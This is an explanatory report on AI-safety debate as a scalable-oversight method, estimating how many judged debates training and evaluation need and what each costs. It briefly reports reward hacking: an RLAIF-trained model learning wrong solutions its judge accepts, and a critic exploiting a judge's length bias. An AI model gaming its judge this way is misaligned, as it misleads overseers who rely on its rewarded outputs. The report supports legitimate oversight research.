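# How many judged debates evaluation and reinforcement-learning training need, and what they cost

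## Judged debates and the objection that they cost too much

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising an AI system on questions that its supervisor cannot answer or check alone. Two AI models, often copies of the same one, argue over an answer, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The judge may know much less than the debaters. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

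A judged debate is one complete transcript together with the judge's verdict on it. A common objection to the method is that developers would need too many judged debates, at too high a price. A common reply is that this objection applies to training a model but hardly at all to evaluating one. Both claims depend on how many judged debates each purpose needs and what each debate costs.

### How a judged debate runs

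*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the game with a person who wants to know where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading there would pick it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the debaters thought would decide the question, so a debate can be short even when the complete case for an answer would be enormous.

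Researchers vary the format of debates, which affects the cost. In many experiments, the experimenter assigns the sides, so one debater has to defend a false answer. In the usual test, which Michael (2024) describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they may show the judge verified quotations from it. A judge who guesses between the two candidate answers is right half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used this test set-up for training.

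In proposer-critic debate, only one player proposes an answer. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob argues that Alaska is wrong but doesn't have to offer an alternative, and the judge accepts or rejects Alice's answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used this format for mathematics problems, with one player writing a solution and the other a critique. In a longer version, the proposer also writes a rebuttal.

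In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In the standard experiment, the consultant has an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Michael calls consultancy a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained on those ratings. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In the experiments that paper reviews, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is therefore the baseline for both cost and accuracy, since a second debater is worth paying for only if the judge reaches better verdicts than without one.

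### What the 2018 proposal was for

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Agents would debate copies of themselves in a zero-sum game, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. The central assumption is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, and training should push the agents towards it. Once trained, the model would answer without a debate, so nearly all the cost would come before deployment.

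The paper's one machine-learning experiment, however, used a search algorithm instead of trained debaters. The algorithm chose which pixels of a handwritten digit each side revealed to the judge, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar debated by revealing six pixels in total, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The experimenters let the liar try all nine false labels for each image and averaged three games per label. Each question therefore took 27 games, so a test against the best available liar can use many more debates than it has questions.

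In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a prompt, here a question, and the model makes one sampled attempt at it, called a rollout. Something outside the model gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Many training methods sample a group of rollouts for the same prompt, compare them with each other, and then adjust the model to make the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Each adjustment, made over a batch of prompts, is called a step. When the reward comes from a model acting as judge, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

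Debate training bases the reward for each attempt on a judged debate. Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each rollout and used each side's share of the votes as its reward, so if six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because each rollout needs its own judged debate, the number of debates grows with the number of prompts per step, rollouts per prompt and training steps. With invented inputs of 100 prompts per step, 10 rollouts per prompt and 500 steps, training would require 500,000 judged debates.

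### Training, evaluation and labelling

Much of the disagreement about cost arises because people have different uses in mind. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two ways to understand the field, as a search for a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy or as a search for a mechanism that catches a false statement when the model makes it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses the adversarial structure of debate only for measurement, ranking models by the outcomes of many contests.

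The number of judged debates needed depends on whether they are used for training, evaluation or labelling. A developer who trains with debate needs a reward for every rollout, for as long as training continues. An evaluator wants to know a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct, and can estimate it from a sample. Labelling requires a verdict on every item, because the verdict determines whether, for example, a company approves or blocks an action, or keeps or discards a document. The cost of labelling therefore rises with the number of items, and high average accuracy does not correct the errors on individual items.

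"Evaluation" has a second meaning in this literature. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate training, observes that most public empirical work treats debate as an evaluation protocol and tests whether it helps a judge reach better verdicts. Those studies evaluate debate itself, whereas an evaluator in this report takes the protocol as given and uses it to measure a model. Both kinds of study estimate a rate from a sample of debates, so the same statistical methods apply.

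Suppose a judge accepts a model's answer in 80 of 100 debates on separate questions. Another 100 questions might have given 77 or 85. The standard error, which is how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling alone, is about four percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%, and if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value. Four times as many debates would halve the interval's width. Power is the probability that a study of a given size will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A study needs few debates to distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, but a great many if the second model is right 82% of the time.

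An evaluator can stop once the interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand, but training needs to continue until the model has learned the task, however precisely the average reward is known.

### Too expensive in what sense?

There is a serious case that debate costs too much. Debate adds at least one argument to every reward, which gives the judge more to read. It also trains two roles that keep changing in response to each other, which makes training slower and less stable. Where model judges are too weak, people have to read the transcripts. A developer that uses debate bears these costs, but its competitors may not, so the method could be affordable and still go unused. Irving and colleagues accept that safe approaches should be competitive with unsafe ones.

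The objection that judged debates cost too much combines several complaints that need separate evidence. One is about the total amount of money. Michael, who advocates debate, comes closest to making this complaint. He expects that a competitive result would take the kind of investment that RLHF pipelines receive, because models are not yet very good at judging and debating. He thinks the work is doable but "might require a lot more human and compute resources", and so might suit organisations that have plenty of both. He made this forecast in October 2024 and gave no figures. It is also milder than the usual objection, since developers do pay for RLHF pipelines.

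A second objection concerns the extra cost of debate over ordinary RLAIF, rather than the total cost. The most direct evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class once by plain RLAIF and once by proposer-critic debate, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge both times. Debate took longer to reach its best accuracy. The researchers had cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a quarter for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the model to produce solutions, while the rest trained it to produce critiques.

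Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with RLAIF, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate's two-point advantage over RLAIF is small, but the RLAIF model got worse as training went on because it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, while the debate-trained model stayed about as accurate through many further steps. Spending the savings from RLAIF on more RLAIF training would therefore have produced a less accurate model. It seems wrong to compare the costs of the two methods as if they produced equivalent models, although the evidence covers only one kind of task and one pair of models.

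The comparison also leaves out failed runs, which are part of the cost of reaching a successful one. In preliminary experiments without word limits, the critic exploited the judge's bias toward longer texts, writing more and more until it won on almost every prompt. Kenton and colleagues think that such exploitation is probably the default result of debate training, and that balancing the game takes care and iteration.

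Of the complaints about cost, the one about human judging time is the hardest to resolve with money. Irving and colleagues raised it themselves, under the heading "Human time is expensive". They proposed training a model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They expected this to need relatively little data because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. To check the model, they proposed showing the same debates to it and to a person. They also suggested that if single judges prove unreliable, a majority vote of several may do better, though this would multiply the hours of human judging.

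Whether weaker models can replace human judges is still in dispute. Michael said that debate would probably need a lot of humans in the loop. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives his worry some support with the finding in its title. If people revise mistaken views after reading a debate and weaker models do not, using a weaker model as the judge saves human hours but loses the benefit that the debate was meant to provide. In mathematics, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a weak model judge was enough to keep training on course. Mathematics may well be an easier case, so this result doesn't show that a weak judge would do as well on a policy report.

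### The reply, and a way to check it

These complaints all concern training. One reply is that evaluation costs very little, because it takes only a few hundred or a few thousand judged debates to estimate a rate, and no unstable two-player reinforcement learning. The closest published claims are narrower. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied proposer-critic debate on code and logic tasks without training the debaters, and found that a single critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost than longer exchanges. That result concerns the cost of each debate, not how many an evaluator needs. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five model pairings tested, those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic had written.

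Arcadia Alignment likewise presents experiments without training as a cheap way to test a debate format before starting a reinforcement-learning run. Its method samples 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Even without training, this takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model and costs roughly $500 for one question, plus about $3 for judging.

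The reply therefore needs checking separately for each use of judged debates. The cost of each use is the number of judged debates multiplied by the price of one. The table shows this cost in total and as a share of the developer's entire spending on the model, for a developer with a budget of $1 million. All the inputs are invented for illustration. The human judge takes half an hour per debate at $60 an hour, and that row leaves out the cost of generating the arguments because it is small compared with the wage.

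| Use | Judged debates | Price of each | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, model judge | 500,000 | $0.05 | $25,000 | 2.5% |
| Evaluation, model judge | 1,000 | $0.05 | $50 | 0.005% |
| Evaluation, human judge | 1,000 | $30 | $30,000 | 3% |
| Labelling, model judge | 2,000,000 | $0.05 | $100,000 | 10% |

If evaluation and training use the same judge at the same price, evaluation costs one five-hundredth as much as training, which seems to answer the objection. If people judge the evaluation debates and a model still judges the training debates, evaluation costs more than training and also takes 500 hours of the judges' time. Whether training costs too much can also depend on the budget. This developer might well accept spending 2.5% of its budget on the run, but a research group with $20,000 could not afford it.

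## What one judged debate costs

A judged debate costs money in up to three places: the text that the debaters read and write, the votes of a model judge, and the time of a human judge. Developers pay for model text by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. Providers usually charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. One judged debate therefore costs:

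(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + (judge votes × cost of a vote) + (human minutes × wage per minute)

The two token terms cover only the debaters, because the cost of a vote already includes what the judge reads and writes. Output includes hidden reasoning, which a model writes before its answer and nobody else in the debate sees. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave every debater a private scratchpad for such reasoning in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The developer pays for a hidden token once, when the model writes it, but pays for a token of public argument again each time another debater or the judge reads it.

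### Rereading the transcript

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the developer has to send the whole transcript before each turn. Suppose the question and instructions take B tokens and each turn adds a tokens. The debater on turn k then reads B + (k − 1)a tokens. Over n turns, the debaters write na tokens and read nB + an(n − 1)/2.

For example, if B is 1,000 and a is 500, the debaters write 1,500 tokens and read 4,500 in a three-turn debate, write 3,000 and read 13,500 in six turns, and write 6,000 and read 45,000 in twelve. Going from six turns to twelve doubles the writing and more than triples the reading, so a debate's cost grows faster than its length. Extra rounds often add little accuracy at test time.

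In a short debate about a long document, though, reading the document costs far more than reading the transcript. The stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Two debaters spoke in each of three rounds, and each argument was limited to 150 words, or about 200 tokens. Over six calls, the debaters read about 42,000 tokens of story and at most about 2,400 tokens of earlier arguments. The judge never saw the story and read at most about 1,200 tokens of debate. A provider's discount on repeated input would reduce the cost of rereading the story, since it is the same in every call.

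In some formats, debaters have no transcript to reread. In experiments reported in Anthropic (2023), each debater wrote one opening statement against an imagined opponent, without seeing the real opponent's statement. The researchers chose this format because earlier models had failed to engage with each other's arguments. It is also cheap, but neither side can answer a claim it did not foresee.

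Generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the best one raises the cost of a debate. Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters used best-of-16 sampling, in which the model drafts each argument 16 times and a second model picks the most persuasive draft. Six arguments therefore take 96 drafts, and the second model has to read all of them. The researchers also discarded drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, but a developer still pays for those drafts.

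### A unit price from Arcadia's bill

Few debate experiments report their costs. Arcadia Alignment reports about $500 for 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about 0.95 cents per call. At that rate, a proposal, a critique and a rebuttal would together cost just under three cents.

This estimate is rougher than it looks because about 95% of the calls were rebuttals. Arcadia sampled 20 of them for every critique, so the average cost per call is close to the cost of a rebuttal, and the total only loosely limits what the other two calls could have cost. For example, if a critique had cost five cents, the average rebuttal would still have cost about three-quarters of a cent, but one complete debate would have cost nearly seven cents.

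Judging cost Arcadia about 0.006 cents per verdict. It ran Qwen3.6-35B, a small open-weight model, for about half an hour per question on an H200 data-centre processor, at a cost of about $3 spread over some 50,000 finished debates. The debaters in a separate three-call debate cost nearly 500 times as much as one verdict.

Arcadia's own cost per finished debate was even lower, about one cent, because many critiques shared a solution and many rebuttals shared a critique. An evaluator who wants a different question for every debate cannot reuse text this way and pays for all three calls each time.

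Arcadia switched off the debaters' reasoning to save money, which made their arguments worse. Without reasoning, a critic would claim several flaws, retract some of them, and only then find a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust it. Arcadia also saved money by having the judge answer with a single token, "yes" or "no". It read the probability that the model gave to each word, so one pass produced a graded score without repeated votes. This works only with a model that exposes those probabilities.

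Arcadia also paid batch prices, which are discounted for calls that don't need an immediate response. Most evaluations can use this discount, but reinforcement learning usually can't, because the developer needs the rewards from one step before taking the next.

### Adding reasoning and more votes

Without these savings, a rebuttal with 2,500 input tokens and 750 output tokens would cost 0.94 cents at the batch rate. This assumes that the debater model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with batches at half price. These prices are illustrative but fit Arcadia's bill fairly well.

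If the question and instructions total 1,000 tokens, and the proposal, critique and rebuttal are 750 tokens each, the debaters read 5,250 tokens and write 2,250. At the full price, this costs five cents, the price assumed earlier for a model-judged debate.

If each debater writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each turn, the three turns produce 15,000 extra output tokens. These cost 22.5 cents and raise the debaters' bill from five cents to 27. More than four-fifths of that bill is for hidden reasoning, which the judge never sees. The cost is proportional to the model's price, so debaters five times as expensive would cost about $1.37.

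A judge that reasons also costs more. If it uses the same model as the debaters, reads the 3,250 tokens of question and debate, and writes 3,000 tokens before deciding, one vote costs about 5.5 cents. Khan and colleagues ran every model judgement twice, with the debaters' order swapped, because model judges tended to favour an answer for its position. Two votes would cost 11 cents. Kenton and colleagues used eight votes for each rollout, which would cost 44 cents, more than the debaters cost.

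But the judge is usually a weaker and cheaper model. If its price were a tenth of the debaters', eight reasoned votes would cost just over four cents, and the debaters' reasoning would again be the largest cost. On one set of coding problems, Arcadia replaced the single-token verdict with eight samples from a reasoning judge and found little change when a critic took part. This is some reason to spend less on the judge's reasoning before cutting the debaters', at least for code.

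### Human judging time and pay

The clearest recent price for a human verdict comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). The researchers recruited judges on Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and paid them $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus 50 cents if they picked the right side. Besides judging the debate, participants filled in a background questionnaire, took a comprehension check, practised on another case, and answered questions about bias after their verdict. Each participant judged only one main debate, so the cost of a verdict includes all these other tasks.

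Some verdicts are also unusable. That study excluded 31 of 400 submissions, some because the participant had read faster than 400 words a minute. If the researchers paid all 400 people, the base pay for each usable verdict was $4.88. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* lost a larger share, with 507 usable responses from about 690 recruits. Judges in its main debate condition earned an average of £16.93 an hour. At that rate, an assumed 15 minutes of judging would cost £4.23 before exclusions.

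Judges who do several debates in a row need to learn the task only once, which spreads the time spent on instructions over several verdicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants completed an average of 8.8 debate tasks each.

Khan and colleagues' annotators, who worked this way, spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each across debates and consultancies. At an assumed $18 an hour, that is about $2.80 per judgement. The transcripts had at most 900 words, which most people can read in about four minutes, so the judges must have spent much of the time thinking, explaining their verdicts and, in some versions, questioning the debaters. In debates, judges who could ask questions between rounds were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript.

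The same experiment required a lot of human work before it produced a usable result. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, kept 21 after training and testing them, and spent five weeks refining the procedure. Only 953 of the 6,476 judgements belong to the final test. Dividing all the annotators' time among those 953 gives more than an hour for each. An additional judgement would take less time, since most of this preparation happens once, but multiplying nine minutes by the number of debates can underestimate the time a small study needs.

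Human verdicts can cost less. In the pilot for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the better judges took a median of 73 seconds over their first judgement and 56 over their second, before they saw the passage. At $18 an hour, those 129 seconds cost about 65 cents. However, these debates did not help the judges.

Hurrying the judge can also reduce accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) paid judges by the hour but deducted a little from their score for every extra round, to discourage long debates. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

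In that study, debate took no more of the judge's effort than consultancy. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies 4.0, so judges had fewer turns in debates. Because debaters wrote more in each round, the total amount of argument was only about 11% smaller. A second debater increases the cost of tokens but may well save some of the judge's time, which is worth more.

Michael and colleagues' debaters were also people, which makes each debate much more expensive. If we assume that everyone earns $20 an hour, that the judge takes 20 minutes, and that each of the two debaters needs 45 minutes to read a story of about 5,000 words and argue about it, judging costs $6.67 and debating costs $30. Using models as debaters removes most of the $30, and the judge's time becomes the largest cost.

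Adding judges multiplies the cost, and discussion among them raises it further. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of judges discussed their verdicts for three to ten minutes with a coordinator present. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

Spending more doesn't always produce verdicts faster. Khan and colleagues' judges could see each story only once, because what they learned from one debate might affect how they judged another about the same story. Each judge had 47 questions in the final test, and the batch took four weeks. An evaluator with few documents and few qualified judges could run out of unused pairings of judge and document before running out of money.

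### How much of a debate a person has to inspect

Having the judge read less can save human time. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, the judge follows a single line of argument, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges read whole transcripts. The research agenda behind Anthropic's 2023 experiments also has the judge weigh the entire argument. The researchers expected this to make debate less brittle but accepted that it would make some questions "extremely expensive to resolve".

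*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse how much human oversight debate needs through a measure called Debate Query Complexity. This is the number of pieces of a debate's transcript that the judge has to look at before reaching a decision. If the number is small, a person can settle a very long debate by looking at a small part of it.

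The time a judge needs depends on what the pieces are as well as how many there are. For example, a Prolific participant judging one debate might compare ten quotations with their source, at 20 seconds each, and earn $1, while a mathematician paid $60 an hour to judge another might check ten steps of a proof, at half an hour each, and earn $300. The judge may also need time to read the definitions that a step relies on.

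A low count also doesn't make the debaters cheaper. They still have to write the parts that the judge never opens, and in a very long debate their tokens could cost more than the judge's wages. Debate Query Complexity therefore helps estimate only the cost of the human judge's time, and even that estimate requires measuring how long the judge spends on each piece.

### Prices by type of judge

The table below collects these prices. The first row comes from Arcadia's bill, and the others use the reasoning debaters from the illustration above, at 27 cents. The Prolific judge earns the 2026 study's $4.50 base pay without the bonus, and the specialist works for an assumed half hour at $60 an hour. The human rows leave out recruitment fees, training and unusable verdicts.

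When people judge a debate, better debaters cost little compared with the judges. Doubling the 27 cents spent on the debaters would raise the price of a Prolific-judged debate by about 6%. The extra money might be well spent, because in 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had used the evidence poorly.

| Judge | Debaters | Judging | Total | Largest term |
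|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, one single-token vote, debaters without reasoning | 2.9 cents | 0.006 cents | about 3 cents | Debater tokens |
| Reasoning model at a tenth of the debaters' price, eight votes | 27 cents | 4 cents | 32 cents | Debater tokens, mainly hidden reasoning |
| Reasoning model at the debaters' price, eight votes | 27 cents | 44 cents | 71 cents | Judge votes |
| Prolific participant, 15 minutes | 27 cents | $4.50 | $4.77 | Human minutes |
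| Specialist, 30 minutes | 27 cents | $30 | $30.27 | Human minutes |

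## How many judged debates an evaluation needs

The number of judged debates an evaluation needs depends on the decision it informs. A company that will release a model only if at least 75% of its answers are correct needs to estimate one rate. A company choosing between two models, or a researcher asking whether debate works better than consultancy, needs to compare two rates, which takes far more debates. The calculations below assume that a judge grading a model makes no mistakes. That assumption doesn't apply to comparisons of protocols, where the researcher measures the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers.

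### Estimating one rate

Suppose each debate is about a different question, and the evaluator drew the questions at random from the kind that matter for the decision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p over n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the evaluator can accept a margin of h on each side, the number of debates is:

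n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

Measuring a rate near 80% with a margin of error of three percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 debates. Because the margin is squared, a one-point margin requires nine times as many, about 6,150, while a ten-point margin requires 62.

The evaluator doesn't know p in advance, but a rough guess is enough. At a margin of three points, the formula gives 203 debates for a rate of 95% and 1,068 for a rate of 50%, which is the worst case. (Very rare failures need a different calculation.)

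For the company with the 75% threshold, 683 debates are plenty if the model is right 80% of the time, since the interval would run from about 77% to 83%. If the model is right 76% of the time, the interval would run from about 73% to 79%, and the company couldn't tell whether the model meets the threshold. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 7,000 debates. Even then, the estimate would fall below 76% about half the time by chance, and the interval would include 75%. An evaluator who wants to be fairly sure of detecting a difference therefore has to plan for statistical power as well as interval width.

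### Comparing two rates

When two models or protocols face separate questions, the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level is:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

An arm is the set of debates for one model or protocol, and d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Telling 75% from 80% takes 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 debates per arm and 2,180 in total.

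Estimating one rate to within five points takes 246 debates, about a ninth as many as a comparison takes. A comparison takes more because it needs two sets of debates, both estimates contain sampling error, and the power requirement roughly doubles the number again.

Evaluators can save more than half of these debates by giving both models or protocols the same questions. The number of shared questions is then:

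n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d²

D is the share of questions on which one side is right and the other wrong. If D is 15%, detecting a five-point difference takes about 460 questions. Each question needs one transcript per side, so the total is about 930 judged transcripts instead of 2,180.

Testing both protocols on the same questions takes fewer debates because the comparison can ignore questions on which they do equally well. Out of 463 questions, the protocols would differ on about 69. A protocol that is five points better would win about 46 of those and lose about 23, a split that would rarely happen by chance if the two were equally good. Sharing questions also prevents one protocol from looking worse only because it received more of the hard ones.

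Pairing reduces the number of judged debates needed only to the extent that the two protocols succeed and fail on the same questions. If their results were independent, protocols with accuracies of 75% and 80% would differ on 35% of questions, and the formula would again give about 1,090 debates per arm. Miller expects some agreement even between unrelated models because some questions are harder for all of them, so he calls the saving "free".

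### What 976 coding problems could detect

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran paired comparisons of this kind between proposer-critic debate and consultancy. They tested three pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on 976 competitive-programming problems, and two more on the 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set. Each ARC task requires inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. They checked programs against hidden tests and ARC answers for an exact match with the target grid. In almost every comparison, they used the same proposer answer under both protocols, so any difference came from the arguments that followed.

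The critic could agree with the proposer, and the consultant always defended its own answer. Judges under consultancy tended to accept whatever they saw. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate but never catches an error. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which averages one F1 score for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The first combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. The second does the same for rejected and incorrect answers. In the 75% example, the judge that accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of only about 43 out of 100.

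Macro-F1 isn't a simple proportion, so the researchers estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew problems at random from their set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculated the difference between the protocols. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | 95% interval |
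|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +10.5 to +17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 | +6.1 to +22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 | +6.2 to +25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to +3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to +3.1 |

The first two rows have the same estimated gain, but the interval from 120 tasks is more than twice as wide as the one from 976 problems. In all three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong answers. The share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. In the two pairings without a clear gain, judges checked answers less themselves after a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge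 checked the answer itself in 82% under consultancy but only 31% under debate.

A study that reports a null result should also report the smallest effect it could reliably have detected. This minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Elasky and colleagues put it at about 3.3 points for the gpt-oss pairing and 4.6 for the smaller Qwen pairing, so they don't claim that debate had no effect there. The intervals give a slightly different limit, since a gain of 3.5 points is still compatible with the gpt-oss data.

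Detecting a one-point gain would take about 10,600 problems (976 × 3.3²) for the gpt-oss pairing and about 20,700 for the smaller Qwen pairing. The ARC-AGI-2 comparisons were much less sensitive. Their intervals imply minimum detectable effects of roughly 12 and 14 points, so they would probably have missed a real five-point gain. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overstate it, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

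More problems would not have removed all of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the judge and its prompt. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen pairing's judge a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which is outside the original interval. With the original prompt and a stronger judge, the gain was 3.3 points, and with both changes it was 1.9, which was no longer statistically significant. In each case, consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same. The interval reflects variation across problems, so running thousands more debates under one prompt would have narrowed it around a figure that depends heavily on that prompt. I expect a second judge prompt would be a better use of the money.

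The same experiments can be used to check the assumption that verdicts differ on 15% of questions. For the gpt-oss pairing, switching from consultancy to debate changed 8% of verdicts. Adding the consultant's defence to a bare answer changed 9% to 20% of verdicts on code and 28% to 35% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles. So 15% seems reasonable for code but too low for ARC-AGI-2, where detecting a five-point difference could take over 1,000 shared questions. A pilot on 100 shared questions would give an evaluator a rough estimate of how often verdicts differ.

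### Shorter debates and more questions

Leaving out rebuttals saves money for more questions and seems to change few verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that adding rebuttals changed one verdict out of 120, seven out of 119, and 36 out of 976. Because so few verdicts changed, the last comparison could have detected an accuracy difference of about 1.7 percentage points, according to the paired formula. The study did not test training, where rebuttals may still matter.

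A debate cost an estimated 5.9 cents with rebuttals and 2.1 cents without them for the larger Qwen pairing, and $1.55 and 76 cents for the Claude pairing. These estimates exclude the proposer's first answer, which the researchers reused, but they suggest that the same budget could cover about two or three times as many questions without rebuttals. Paying for a second consultant instead of a critic didn't work as well. On code, it produced no clear gain for the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller pairing's judge worse.

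The researchers estimate that all the full debates and consultancies for the five pairings cost about $600, excluding first answers, failed runs and exploratory work. Running both protocols on 10,600 problems would cost about $50 at the gpt-oss pairing's prices and about $32,000 at the Claude pairing's. However, ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set has only 120 tasks, so the researchers would run out of questions before spending that much.

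### Testing several differences at once

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive, and Elasky and colleagues made about 30 in all. Holm's correction sets a stricter standard for significance when a study tests several differences. Their three main gains remain significant if the correction covers only the five main comparisons.

An evaluator who plans several comparisons should allow for them before choosing a sample size. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which the experts cooperate, with two consultants who argue independently, and with a judge who gets no help. These four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons. Dividing a 5% false-alarm rate equally among the six would raise the number of shared questions needed in the earlier example from 460 to about 710.

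Even very large tests may not separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, to reanalyse the scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after correction. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have found more differences.

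### Many debates on few questions

A thousand debates are worth a thousand independent observations only if their questions are unrelated. When an evaluator runs K debates on each of n questions, Miller's variance formula becomes:

variance of the estimated rate = (V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the chance of a correct answer varies from question to question, and W measures how much results vary when the same question is debated again. Running more debates on each question reduces only the error due to W, so the evaluator has to add questions to reduce the error due to V.

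In Miller's worked example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table applies these values to 1,000 debates.

| Questions | Debates on each | Standard error | Equivalent number of separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points | 29 |

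Even an unlimited number of debates on 100 questions would give only as much precision as 300 debates on separate questions. Comparisons between models have the same problem. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 shared questions, and raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. With debates, that would take 3,960 transcripts instead of 396. About 610 questions with one debate per model would achieve the same 7.5 points with 1,220 transcripts.

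Repeated debates make more sense when questions are expensive, such as when an expert has to write each one. They also make sense if the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of questions, such as prompts that a model must handle correctly before release. V then no longer contributes to the error, since there are no other questions to generalise to, and repeated debates reduce all of the error that remains.

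Reading the probabilities of a single-token verdict, as Arcadia did, removes the random variation in the judging. It removes only part of W, because the debaters' arguments would still vary between runs.

Different questions can also be related. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller treats each such group as a cluster and corrects the standard error as follows:

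clustered SE = √(SE² + S/n²)

To find S, the evaluator takes every ordered pair of results within a cluster, multiplies their differences from the overall average, and adds up the products. If results in a cluster tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they always agree, each cluster provides only as much information as one observation.

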